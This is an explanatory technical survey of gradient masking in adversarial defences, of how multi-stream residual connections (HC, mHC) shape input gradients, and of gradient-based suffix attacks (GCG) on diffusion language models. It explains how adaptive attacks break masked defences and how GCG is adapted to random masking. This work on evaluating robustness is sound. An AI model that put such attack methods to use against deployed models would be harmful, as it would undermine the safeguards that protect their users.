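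The pattern of connections between layers can, on its own, also change how consistent gradients are. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) uses "shattered" in a different sense, for gradients that lose their structure as a network gets deeper. In a plain 50-layer network, gradients were indistinguishable from white noise, while in a residual network of the same depth they kept some correlation. The paper is about why deep networks are hard to train, so applying its result to attacks is an inference.

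### The k-winners-take-all activation

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to break gradient search on purpose. They doubted that anyone could eliminate adversarial inputs without losing accuracy, so they asked whether a network could make them hard to find instead. Their only change to the architecture was the activation function. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The k-winners-take-all function looks at a whole layer's output, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

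$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tiny change to the input can push one value out of a layer's top $k$ and bring another in. The next layer then receives a different set of values and its output jumps, which can change the top $k$ in every later layer. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a sufficiently wide layer, even small changes to the input almost always change which values are in the top $k$.

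Training needs gradients as well. "Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" argues that the designer can still train the network while the attacker struggles, because a network has far more weights than inputs, which makes the jumps in its output dense as the input varies but sparse as the weights vary. The paper also argues that a smooth substitute for the activation would not help an attacker, who would have to use it in every layer, where the errors would build up.

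Their tests seemed to support the design. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, with $k$ set to a tenth of each layer's output. The original robust accuracy is the lowest over several attacks. The last column comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

| Activation and training | Unattacked accuracy | Original robust accuracy | Re-evaluated robust accuracy |
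|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | Not retested |
| k-winners, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | Not retested |
| k-winners, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Xiao and colleagues checked for gradient masking, but their check was too weak to rule it out. Adversarial inputs transferred from other networks did less damage than PGD on the network itself, which they took as a good sign. On the ordinarily trained k-winners network, accuracy was 62.6% under a transfer attack and 13.3% under PGD. But as Tramèr and colleagues point out, transfer attacks often fail when the two networks differ internally, even if they share an architecture, so a transfer attack that does worse than PGD is weak evidence against masking. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) similarly objects that the original tests ignored an attacker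 who could query the network and had its training data.

Both groups plotted the loss around test images, but they interpreted similar plots differently. Xiao and colleagues computed it at 2,500 points, along the gradient and a random direction. The surface was smooth for ReLU and jagged for k-winners, and they offered this as the explanation for their network's resistance. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest while changing the input by at most 0.1%. The gap stayed nearly flat, jumped to a new level and stayed flat again. The gradient within a flat stretch does not indicate the drop at its edge.

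They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial inputs by chance. They then estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations at each step, which smooths over the plateaus as a wide window smooths over the ripple. After 100 steps, almost none of the reported robustness remained. The adversarially trained network scored 0.16%, far below the score of adversarial training with ReLU in the original tests, presumably because, as with thermometer encoding, it had trained against an attack that could not find its weaknesses.

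By this count the successful attack needs about two million evaluations of the network per image, which is a large increase. Athalye and colleagues would not count that as protection. In their view, a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than an equally vulnerable one that takes one second. The work-factor view of Ehghaghi and colleagues is less strict, but even on that view two million is only an upper bound. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether ordinary gradient descent would succeed with some smooth version of the activation, which could take far fewer evaluations.

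### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Four years later, a more elaborate design went through a similar cycle. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) changed the input and output of a 152-layer residual network. The network received four copies of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, each with random noise, shifts and small changes of contrast and colour. It then combined predictions from many intermediate layers, because the researchers had noticed that after an attack on the final layer, the middle layers' predictions often still match the original object.

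Fort and Lakshminarayanan combine the layers' predictions with a method called CrossMax. It first subtracts each layer's highest class score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score that any layer gives it. Finally, it takes the third-highest remaining score for each class, so that one badly fooled layer cannot decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noted that the layer supplying this score keeps changing as an attacker tries to raise it, which they described as a cat-and-mouse setup. This switching also gives the loss many kinks.

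Without any adversarial training, an ensemble of three such networks reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The best adversarially trained entry on a public leaderboard reached 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Another encouraging sign was that attacks on the network changed images in ways that people could interpret, instead of adding what looks like noise. The designers concluded that CrossMax was "very likely not accidentally masking gradients".

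Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found severe gradient masking and traced it to the random changes and the method of combining predictions. Their plots of the loss around an image show a rugged surface, but PGD needs a steady slope. They tested a single network rather than the ensemble of three, so the fair baselines are its accuracies under AutoAttack, 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Adaptive attacks cut these to about 11% and 14%.

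Those are the corrected figures. The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, and Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed why. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured the limit of 8 from the previous round's altered image instead of from the original. The perturbation grew to about 16 after two rounds and 24 after three, and could reach 160 after twenty. The attackers acknowledged the mistake. Evaluation errors can therefore understate a defence's robustness as well as overstate it.

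Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the design that combined all 54 layers where it reads out a prediction. That is still less than half of the original 48% and, like the 11% and 14%, is only an upper bound. Ordinary networks fall to about zero under such attacks, so the design may have given a small real gain, or the adaptive attacks may still be missing some adversarial examples.

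He also observed that some successful attacks within the limit seemed to change what people saw, so the altered images may not fit the definition of an adversarial input. At a lecture, the audience agreed with the network that an altered house was a road and that an altered sea was a mountain. This was an informal test with two images and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't show how often this happens. If it is common, some of the attack's successes on this network were not errors.

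### Masking that nobody intended

An architecture change can mask gradients by accident, even if the designer only wanted to make training more stable. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke ended with the function $\log(\exp(y))$. Mathematically this returns $y$ unchanged, but computing it made the gradients numerically unstable. The defence failed once they removed the function.

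Differentially private training is a clearer example. It limits how much a network can reveal about any one data point by clipping the gradients with respect to the weights and adding noise to them. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, used it to train two small networks to read handwritten digits. On one network, with a high clipping limit and a lot of noise, PGD's success rate levelled off below 100% however many steps the attack took. Earlier researchers had seen similar plateaus and suggested that privacy improved robustness.

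The boundary attack, however, uses only the network's predicted label, not its gradients. Within a fixed distance, it succeeded on 98.3% of images for one of these private networks and on 19.1% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Many of the private network's gradients were zero, and the rest ranged from about −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 under ordinary training.

The second network, adapted from an older design called LeNet, showed no plateau under the same training settings, although the boundary attack showed that private training had made it more vulnerable too. Boenisch and colleagues therefore attributed the plateau to the combination of noise, clipping and architecture. The architecture affected whether PGD could find a real weakness, although nobody had designed it with attacks in mind. Knowing that an architecture was designed for other purposes does not show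 whether its gradients are a reliable guide for attacks.

### What later evaluations kept

These older results concern small image classifiers, mostly tested on CIFAR, and do not show that any current language model masks its gradients. More broadly, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems. Adversarial training has held up under adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other threat models and reduces accuracy on unattacked inputs.

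The lasting result of this research is mainly a set of testing practices. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that excludes networks that have zero gradients, use random components or run an optimisation loop. These exclusions closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradients. The leaderboard's designers said that no standard test could yet measure such networks reliably, without ruling out that they could be robust. The rule would exclude Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which uses random components, even though that defence's designers compared it with the leaderboard. It would apparently admit k-winners-take-all, which is deterministic and has non-zero gradients on its plateaus.

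RobustBench scores its entries with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. One uses no gradients, and another uses a loss that does not change when the network's scores are all multiplied by the same number. AutoAttack also flags results that look unreliable, and Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so the benchmark needs these submissions. Nearly all of the 13 defences they broke had already been tested with an adaptive attack. Ensemble Everything Everywhere supports their view, since a standard attack suite with a special mode for randomised models still overestimated its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 by more than 30 percentage points.

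AttackBench, the framework in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), evaluates the attacks themselves. It gives every attack the same budget, counting both forward and backward passes, and keeps the best perturbation each attack finds instead of the last one. It then measures how far each attack falls short of the best result from any tested attack. This exposes a weak attack if the collection includes a stronger one, but if a network's design defeats all of them, they will all appear close to the best.

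## How multi-stream residual connections change the gradients an attacker uses

Designers usually change residual connections to make large models train more stably and perform better, rarely with attacks in mind. As with the differentially private digit classifiers, a change made for another purpose can still affect how well a gradient attack works. In a network with several parallel residual streams, the gradient takes a different route from the loss back to the input. The effect on the gradient can be derived algebraically in simple cases, and researchers have measured how trained models use their streams. As of December 2026, however, there appears to be no published experiment that runs a gradient-based input attack on otherwise matched single-stream and multi-stream models. Any claim about how the two would compare under attack is therefore a prediction.

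### One stream: a sum over paths

In the ordinary residual update, $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$, a small change to $x_l$ changes $x_{l+1}$ by the factor $I + J_l$. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the stream passing through unchanged, and $J_l$ is the layer's Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every output of $F_l$ with respect to every input. By the chain rule, the derivative across several layers is the product of their factors. For three layers, this gives

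$$(I + J_3)(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_3 + J_2J_1 + J_3J_1 + J_3J_2 + J_3J_2J_1$$

Each of the eight terms corresponds to a path that the gradient can take back to the input, going through or around each layer. The term $I$ goes around all three layers, and $J_3J_2J_1$ goes through all three. A network with 40 such layers has $2^{40}$ paths, or about a trillion. The attacker's gradient is the sum of the terms for all these paths, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's last hidden state.

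### Several streams around one layer

Zhu and colleagues introduced hyper-connections, or HC, in 2024. An HC network keeps $n$ copies of the stream, usually four, as the rows of a matrix $X$. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, added a constraint on how the streams mix, and called the result manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. Both designs use the same update:

$$X' = H_{\text{res}}X + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}F(H_{\text{pre}}X)$$

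$H_{\text{pre}}$ contains one read weight $r_j$ for each stream, and the layer $F$ runs once on the weighted sum of the streams, a single vector of ordinary width. $H_{\text{post}}$ contains one write weight $w_i$ for each stream, which sets how much of the layer's output goes into that stream. The mixing matrix $H_{\text{res}}$, with entries $h_{ij}$, recombines the old streams without passing them through the layer.

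If we hold these weights fixed, the derivative of new stream $i$ with respect to old stream $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial x_j} = h_{ij}I + w_i r_j J$$

With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the familiar $I + J$. Four streams give 16 such blocks, but they all use the same Jacobian $J$ because the layer runs only once.

The network computes the weights separately for each token from the current contents of the streams, so the full derivative has extra terms for how the weights respond to the input. Standard software for computing gradients includes these terms automatically. The functions that produce the weights are smooth and involve no rounding or random choices, so the design of these connections doesn't introduce the jumps or randomness that Athalye and colleagues found behind many masked gradients. One component of mHC runs a short loop, but only on a four-by-four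 matrix.

### What the mHC constraint limits

The loop enforces mHC's main constraint by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the mixing matrix until the matrix is approximately doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix can redistribute a signal among the streams but can't increase the signal's overall size. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this limit holds over any number of layers.

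HC has no such limit, and Xie and colleagues found that large HC models trained unstably. In models with 27 billion weights, they multiplied the mixing matrices of successive layers and took the absolute values of the product's entries. The largest row sum gave the most that a forward signal could grow, and the largest column sum gave the most that a backward gradient could grow. This gain peaked at about 3000 in HC and 1.6 in mHC. An exact constraint would give 1, but mHC stops after 20 rounds of rescaling, which leaves a small error.

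The gain of 1.6 covers only the mixing matrices, not the layers, which add the term $w_i r_j J$. In mHC, each read weight lies between 0 and 1 and each write weight between 0 and 2, so with four streams the routing weights can multiply the effect of a layer's Jacobian by nearly 8. Suppose each layer on its own can amplify a change by at most a factor of $K$. With the residual connection included, the limit is $1 + K$ for an ordinary layer and $1 + 8K$ for a four-stream mHC layer, before counting how the weights respond to the input. Few layers will come near the mHC limit, but it shows that the constraint alone does not make the network less sensitive to its input. The constraint also does not provide a certified radius, a distance within which a proof rules out adversarial inputs.

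This gap has already caused problems in training. According to Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a four-stream model with 314 billion weights, write weights above 1 repeatedly amplified the layers' outputs, and extreme values built up with depth. To address this, the developers gradually lowered the maximum write weight from 2 to 1 during pretraining.

A gain of 3000 applied equally to the whole gradient would not affect an attack based on gradient signs. In HC, however, the product of mixing matrices depends on where a path joins the streams, so different paths can have very different gains. This could change the direction of the total gradient as well as its size. The constraint in mHC removes most of the variation in gain from the mixing path.

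### A two-stream example

Suppose each of two streams holds a single number. The mixing matrix keeps 90% of each stream and takes 10% from the other, so its rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). All read and write weights are 0.5, and the layer computes $F(u) = au$ with $a = 1$. One step of the network multiplies the pair of streams by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} + 0.25a\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

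If both streams hold the same value, such as (1, 1), mixing leaves them unchanged. The layer's input is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and it adds half of its output to each stream, which gives (1.5, 1.5). If the streams hold opposite values, such as (1, −1), the layer's input is zero and it adds nothing, while mixing shrinks the pair to (0.8, −0.8). Any pair of values is the sum of an equal pair and an opposite pair, so these two gains, 1.5 and 0.8, describe the whole network.

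| Network | Gain per layer | Gain over ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| One stream, $a = 1$ | 2 | 1024 |
| Two streams, shared part, $a = 1$ | 1.5 | About 58 |
| Two streams, difference part, $a = 1$ | 0.8 | About 0.11 |
| Two streams, shared part, $a = 2$ | 2 | 1024 |

If the input enters both streams equally, the input gradient of the two-stream network is about 18 times smaller than that of the single-stream network. PGD still takes the same steps, because it uses only the sign of the gradient, which is positive in both networks. The smaller gradient is therefore not evidence of robustness. If the classifier compares two class scores and both become 18 times smaller, the same class still has the higher score on every input, so the classifier's decisions don't change either.

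Training can also undo the difference. The shared part grows by a factor of $1 + a/2$ per layer, so if every layer learns $a = 2$, the gain returns to 2 and the two-stream network computes exactly what the single-stream network did with $a = 1$. Real layers usually rescale their input to a standard size first, which cancels any change that multiplies all the read weights equally. The write weights still matter, but a layer can make up for small ones by learning larger outputs.

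### Every stream starts from the same input

The difference part matters to an attacker only if the input can affect it. Raschka, who writes guides to language-model architectures, explains that DeepSeek's V4 models copy each token's embedding into all four streams before the first block. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in the released DeepSeek-V4-Flash model. At the first layer, the streams had a cosine similarity of 1.0, meaning they pointed in exactly the same direction.

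Each stream starts as a copy of the input, and mixing keeps the streams identical in the forward pass because each row of the mixing matrix sums to 1. They separate only when a layer adds its output to them with unequal write weights. Until then, the design reduces to an ordinary residual network with a rescaled layer, $x' = x + wF(\rho x)$, where $w$ is the common write weight and $\rho$ is the sum of the read weights.

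The gradient with respect to the embedding is the sum of the gradients with respect to its copies. For the path that goes around every layer, any doubly stochastic mixing leaves this sum unchanged, so the attacker gets the same total as without mixing. For paths that go through a layer, Zhao and colleagues show that the gradient reaching stream $j$ is $r_j g_z$, where $r_j$ is the stream's read weight and $g_z$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's single input vector. These contributions can cancel when summed in HC, which allows negative read weights, but not in mHC, which doesn't.

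Adding streams does not by itself change a model's robustness, and the clearest evidence comes from converting an existing model. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* started from ModernBERT, a pretrained single-stream text encoder, and wrapped each layer in two or four streams. The initial routing weights did not depend on the input and were set so that every stream held the same values as the original single stream. Apart from rounding, the new network initially computes the same function as the old one, so it has the same adversarial inputs and input gradients, and PGD or GCG would do equally well on both. Any difference under attack must come from how later training uses the streams.

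### How routing changes the weight of each path

Once training has made the streams differ, the gradient is still a sum over paths, but each path has its own weight. Take two successive layers and ignore mixing between them. The path through both is weighted by how much the second layer reads from the streams to which the first one wrote:

$$\sum_s w_s^{(1)} r_s^{(2)}$$

If the first layer writes only to stream 1 and the second reads only from stream 2, this sum is zero. The second layer then doesn't receive the first layer's output, and the term $J_2J_1$ disappears from the gradient. This can't happen in a single-stream network, because every layer reads everything that earlier layers have written.

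Changing the weights of the paths can reverse the gradient's direction, which rescaling can't do. Suppose the two-stream example has only one layer and $a = -1.5$. The single-stream network computes $x - 1.5x = -0.5x$, so an attacker who wants to raise the output lowers $x$. The two-stream network computes $x - 0.75x = 0.25x$, so the attacker raises $x$. Neither gradient is masked, since each gives the correct direction for its own network. But an attack computed on one network would fail on the other, and someone might mistake this failed transfer for robustness.

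Attackers can also change the weights of the paths themselves. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, introduced the Skip Gradient Method for image networks. It leaves the forward pass alone and multiplies each layer's Jacobian by a decay factor $\gamma$ in the backward pass, so that each factor in the product becomes

$$I + \gamma J$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, paths that go around layers count for more in the gradient. In the two-stream example with equal streams, each factor is $I + 0.5J$, which is the Skip Gradient Method's expression with $\gamma = 0.5$. The two-stream network also halves the layer's contribution in the forward pass, so its gradient is exact. The Skip Gradient Method scales only the backward pass, so its direction deliberately differs from the true gradient of the network on which the attacker computes it.

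Attacks that follow this wrong direction transfer better to other networks. Wu and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD on 5,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 16, and tested the resulting images on Inception V3, a network with a different design. Attacks computed on a 152-layer residual network succeeded 26.6% of the time with the ordinary gradient and 44.8% with the adjusted one. For attacks computed on DenseNet-201, which has many more skip connections, the rate rose from 36.0% to 65.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that skip connections expose low-level information that different networks share.

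When the attacker has the target's weights, the method adds little to a strong attack. On the 152-layer network, ordinary PGD succeeded on 99.91% of images and the adjusted version on 99.87%. The method helped a weaker attack that takes a single gradient step, raising its success rate from 71.5% to 76.9%.

Wu and colleagues also found that the single-step attack succeeded less often on deeper networks, for example, less often with 152 layers than with 18. They thought this was probably because the loss changes more steeply in deeper networks, which makes one gradient a poor guide over a long step. But a ten-step attack fooled the 152-layer network on almost every image, so the single-step results alone would make depth look more protective than it was.

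An attacker could adjust a multi-stream network in the same way, with separate factors for the mixing matrix, the read weights and the write weights. The attacker would have more factors to tune than in a single-stream network, but also more ways to find a useful direction. I expect this would help transfer attacks most, as it did for Wu and colleagues.

### How trained models use their streams

Several large models released in 2026 use multi-stream connections. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash have four mHC streams. V4.1-Flash also has four, in a faster variant where each layer computes the next layer's read weights in advance. Motif 3 uses its modified version of mHC. Zhao and colleagues also list Tencent's Hy4-preview, which keeps four streams but fixes the mixing matrix to the identity, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a gated residual connection across four branches. The developers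 adopted these designs for performance. In Xie and colleagues' tests, mHC raised the 27-billion-weight model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 59.0% to 63.4%, and four streams increased training time by 6.7%.

Zhao and colleagues examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters. For each of its 86 attention and feed-forward sublayers, they computed an effective number of streams, which is 1 if a single stream gets all the weight and 4 if all four get equal weight. The average was about 2.0 for reading from the streams and 1.8 for writing to them. The favoured streams changed with depth, most clearly for reading. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight in 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half of the network, and stream 2 or 3 had it in 36 of the 42 in the second half. After the first layer, the streams differed from each other, with an average cosine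 similarity of 0.40.

The mixing matrices did much less. Based on Zhao and colleagues' figures, each stream took on average about 9% of its mixed value from the other streams in layers 0 to 21, close to the 10% in the two-stream example, and only about 2% in layers 22 to 42. To test whether this mixing mattered, they replaced the matrices with the identity. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose by 1.9% when they did this in the later layers and by 41% in the earlier layers.

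In another test, replacing each early mixing matrix with its average over many tokens, so that it no longer depended on the input, raised perplexity by only 0.2%. The input-dependent part of the mixing therefore contributes little to the model's predictions on ordinary text. The extra terms it adds to the attacker's gradient may also matter little, but the test did not cover adversarial prompts, which are far from ordinary text.

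Smaller models can use their streams even less evenly. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied hyper-connection models with 120 million and 360 million weights. They found that mixing often stayed close to the identity and one stream carried most of the signal, so the network behaved much like a single-stream one. Making the streams different at the start of training reduced this collapse and improved performance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far larger model trained separately, did not collapse in this way. The number of streams a model has therefore does not show how many it effectively uses.

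Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested whether streams can replace each other. In an mHC model with 781 million weights, they set two of the four streams to zero at a given layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then restored one of the two, which undid 58% to 84% of the change on average, depending on the pair. Streams 0 and 2 were largely interchangeable, but when streams 1 and 3 were zeroed, restoring stream 3 undid more of the change (82%) than restoring stream 1 (67%). The model correctly answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the pattern may not hold for stronger models.

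Streams can also specialise if they are trained on different objectives. In the retrieval encoders built from ModernBERT, the researchers trained half the streams to match documents by their words and the other half to match them by meaning. They then backpropagated each objective separately and measured the size of its gradient in each stream. Each gradient was concentrated in its own streams in the last layers, but spread broadly across all streams through most of the network. When the streams shared both objectives, they stayed nearly identical throughout. The gain from specialising remained when the researchers fixed the mixing matrices to the identity and retrained, so it came from the read and write weights. These measurements give the size of the gradient inside the network, but not its direction at the input, which an attacker needs.

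### A residual rule with a smaller sensitivity bound

A different change to the residual connection comes with both a theoretical argument about robustness and results under attack. Abdullaev, Tkachenko and Nguyen (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting*, kept a single stream but made each layer add back some of the network's original input $Y_0$:

$$Y_{l+1} = F_l(Y_l) + tY_0 + (1 - t)Y_l$$

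Here $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns. The argument uses the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If every layer has Lipschitz constant $K$, the bound for an ordinary residual network with $n$ layers grows as $(1 + K)^n$. With the new rule it grows as $(1 + K - t)^n$, so the ratio of the two is about

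$$\left(1 - \frac{t}{1 + K}\right)^n$$

With $K = 1$, $t = 0.2$ and 12 layers, the new upper bound on sensitivity is about 28% of the old one. However, a network with a smaller upper bound is not necessarily less sensitive in practice, and the trained layers may have a different $K$ under the new rule. Lower sensitivity also does not help if the gap between the class scores shrinks by the same factor, as it did in the two-stream example.

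The measured gains were small. On DeiT, a 12-layer image transformer, the rule raised accuracy under PGD from 43.9% to 45.3% when each pixel could change by at most 1 out of 255. Accuracy on unattacked images rose from 72.0% to 72.2%. On another network, FAN, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.2% to 46.2%. Abdullaev and colleagues report that the advantage persisted at larger limits. They used two standard attacks, PGD and its single-step relative, so gains of about one percentage point could mean that adversarial inputs were slightly farther away or that the attacks were slightly worse at finding them.

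They also trained a small language model and randomly swapped words in its test text. The new rule lowered perplexity from 55.2 to 54.6 on the altered text and from 34.3 to 33.8 on clean text. The swaps raised perplexity by about 61% with or without the new rule, so the rule made the model slightly better overall but no less sensitive to the swaps.

By the same kind of calculation, mHC has no such advantage, and its limit per layer can be higher than an ordinary residual network's. Even if the write weights had no upper range, as in the final stage of Motif 3's pretraining, the limit for four streams would still be $1 + 4K$.

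### Are more streams harder to attack?

The intuitive argument that multi-stream residual connections improve robustness is that the streams hold different information, so an attacker has to corrupt all of them. On this argument, the gradient is also divided among the streams, which makes the search for an adversarial input harder, so attacks fail more often.

Streams sometimes learn to hold different information, as in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but this depends on how the model is trained. The streams stayed nearly identical in the retrieval encoders trained without specialised objectives, and one stream dominated in the small HC models.

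Even when the streams differ, an attacker can corrupt them all at once, because a single change to a token's embedding enters every stream and each layer reads all the streams through one weighted sum. Designs that give instructions and data separate streams of tokens are different because the inputs themselves are separate. The streams also lack a safeguard like CrossMax to keep one badly fooled part from deciding the result. At the end of DeepSeek's V4 models, a learned weighted sum combines the four streams, so a large enough error in one of them can change the total. Peng and colleagues found that a model can partly make up for a stream that has been set to zero, but an attacker would choose changes that the other streams do not correct.

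Dividing the gradient among the streams does not weaken the search either, because the parts add up again at the embedding. Software written for single-stream models might read the gradient from only one of the copies, or treat the routing weights as constants. The attack would then follow an incomplete gradient, and a lower success rate would come from this mistake in the evaluation.

And even if attacks did fail more often, the success rate alone would not show that the model was safer.

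### Predictions for the missing experiment

PGD and GCG would probably succeed about equally often against two matched models, one trained with a single stream and the other with four mHC streams. The routing is smooth, the input enters all the streams, and in the one large model studied in detail, the mixing is close to the identity in the later layers. The size of the raw gradient might well differ, but neither attack depends on it. There is also little reason to expect fewer adversarial inputs, since nothing in the design or its usual training objective favours a greater distance between ordinary inputs and adversarial ones.

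This prediction could fail in a few ways. GCG uses the gradient at the current token to estimate the effect of replacing it with another. In mHC, a new token also changes the routing weights at its position, and if they change a lot, the estimates could be less accurate and GCG's shortlists of candidate tokens worse. GCG would then do worse on the multi-stream model than on the single-stream one, while a search without gradients would do about as well on both. Unconstrained HC is harder to predict, because its paths can have very different gains and its read weights can be negative. Streams that training has pushed to specialise might also behave differently from the mostly shared streams of current models.

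Comparing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an existing single-stream model would not test any of this, because the two would also differ in size, training data and attention design. Starting with the converted ModernBERT encoders would take less compute. Before further training, the one-stream and four-stream versions should give identical results under attack, so comparing them would check whether the attack software handles the streams correctly. If both versions were then fine-tuned identically, any gap that opened between their results would be the first direct evidence of what the extra streams do.

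## Language-model designs on which standard gradient attacks do worse

Multi-stream models still lack this kind of comparison, but researchers have already run it for several other designs. The most striking results are for diffusion language models, on which gradient attacks that work on conventional models have mostly failed. A version adapted to how these models generate text succeeds far more often, so much of the failure comes from the attacks rather than the models.

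### How a diffusion language model writes

A conventional language model is autoregressive, meaning that it writes one token at a time from left to right, and each token depends only on the text before it. A masked diffusion model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks, called mask tokens, and fills them in over many steps. At each step it predicts a token for every blank at once, using the prompt and any tokens already filled in on either side. The decoding program keeps some of the predictions, often those with the highest probability, and turns the rest back into blanks. In the usual versions, a kept token stays until the end.

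Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the reply has room for four tokens. The model might assign its highest probability to "Paris" in the third position, so the program keeps that word and blanks the others. The model then fills in "It", "is" and the full stop, using "Paris" as context.

To train such a model, developers hide random parts of ordinary text and teach the model to restore them. An attacker can use the same loss. For a prompt $x$, an attacker's suffix $s$ and a target reply $y$, it is

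$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[-\sum_{i \in m} \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_{\text{visible}})\Big]$$

Here $m$ is a random set of hidden positions, $y_{\text{visible}}$ is the rest of the target reply, and $\mathbb{E}_m$ is the average over the possible sets. A 128-token reply has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ sets that hide at least one token, so nobody can compute the average exactly.

In an autoregressive model, one backward pass gives the exact gradient of the loss that GCG uses. In a diffusion model, it gives the gradient for one masking pattern, and another pattern can give a different gradient. If swapping in a certain token lowers the loss by 1 under 60% of the masks and raises it by 1 under the other 40%, the swap lowers the loss by 0.2 on average. But a gradient from a single mask points the wrong way 40% of the time. Averaging over 25 masks cuts this to about 15%, and averaging over 101 masks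 cuts it to about 2% but takes 101 times as much compute.

Random masks also weaken GCG's final check of its shortlisted swaps, because the loss of each candidate is then an estimate too.

### Short suffixes against two pairs of models

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran compared two diffusion models with autoregressive models of the same size, pairing LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. They adapted GCG to search for a suffix that made the correct answer to a general-knowledge question less likely, so they measured lost accuracy, whereas most GCG tests count harmful replies. They ran the attack on 50 examples, using suffixes of 4 or 8 tokens and 50 steps per search, and computed each gradient from a single random mask.

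| Model | Type | Largest degradation | Shortest suffix causing a 20% drop | Average gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | −0.020 | None | 2,100 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Autoregressive | +0.440 | 8 tokens | 427 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | +0.050 | None | 1,472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Autoregressive | +0.250 | 4 tokens | 1,627 |

The attack did serious damage to both autoregressive models and almost none to the diffusion models. LLaDA answered slightly better with the suffix. LLaDA's gradients were about five times as large as LLaMA-3's, and Dream's were only about 10% smaller than Qwen2.5's, so vanishing gradients can't explain the difference. Over the 50 steps, the loss climbed steadily on the autoregressive models, as the attack intended, but went up and down erratically on the diffusion models. The researchers attribute this to the random masks, which make the gradient point in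 a different direction each time.

The gap may arise partly because LLaDA and Dream do poorly on these questions even without an attack. In a larger test on the same dataset, LLaDA answered only 18.5% correctly with no attack and Dream 22.0%, against 54.5% for LLaMA-3 and 40.0% for Qwen2.5. At those rates, LLaDA would get about nine of 50 questions right and Dream eleven, so the attack could not lower either model's accuracy much.

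Using one mask per gradient is also the weakest way to attack a model with random parts. Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised image defences by averaging the gradient over several runs, and the same could be done here. Yadav and colleagues used their attack to probe the loss and did not try to make it as strong as possible. They claim resistance only to "this class of short gradient-based suffix attacks" and say that longer suffixes, larger budgets and attacks designed for diffusion models remain untested.

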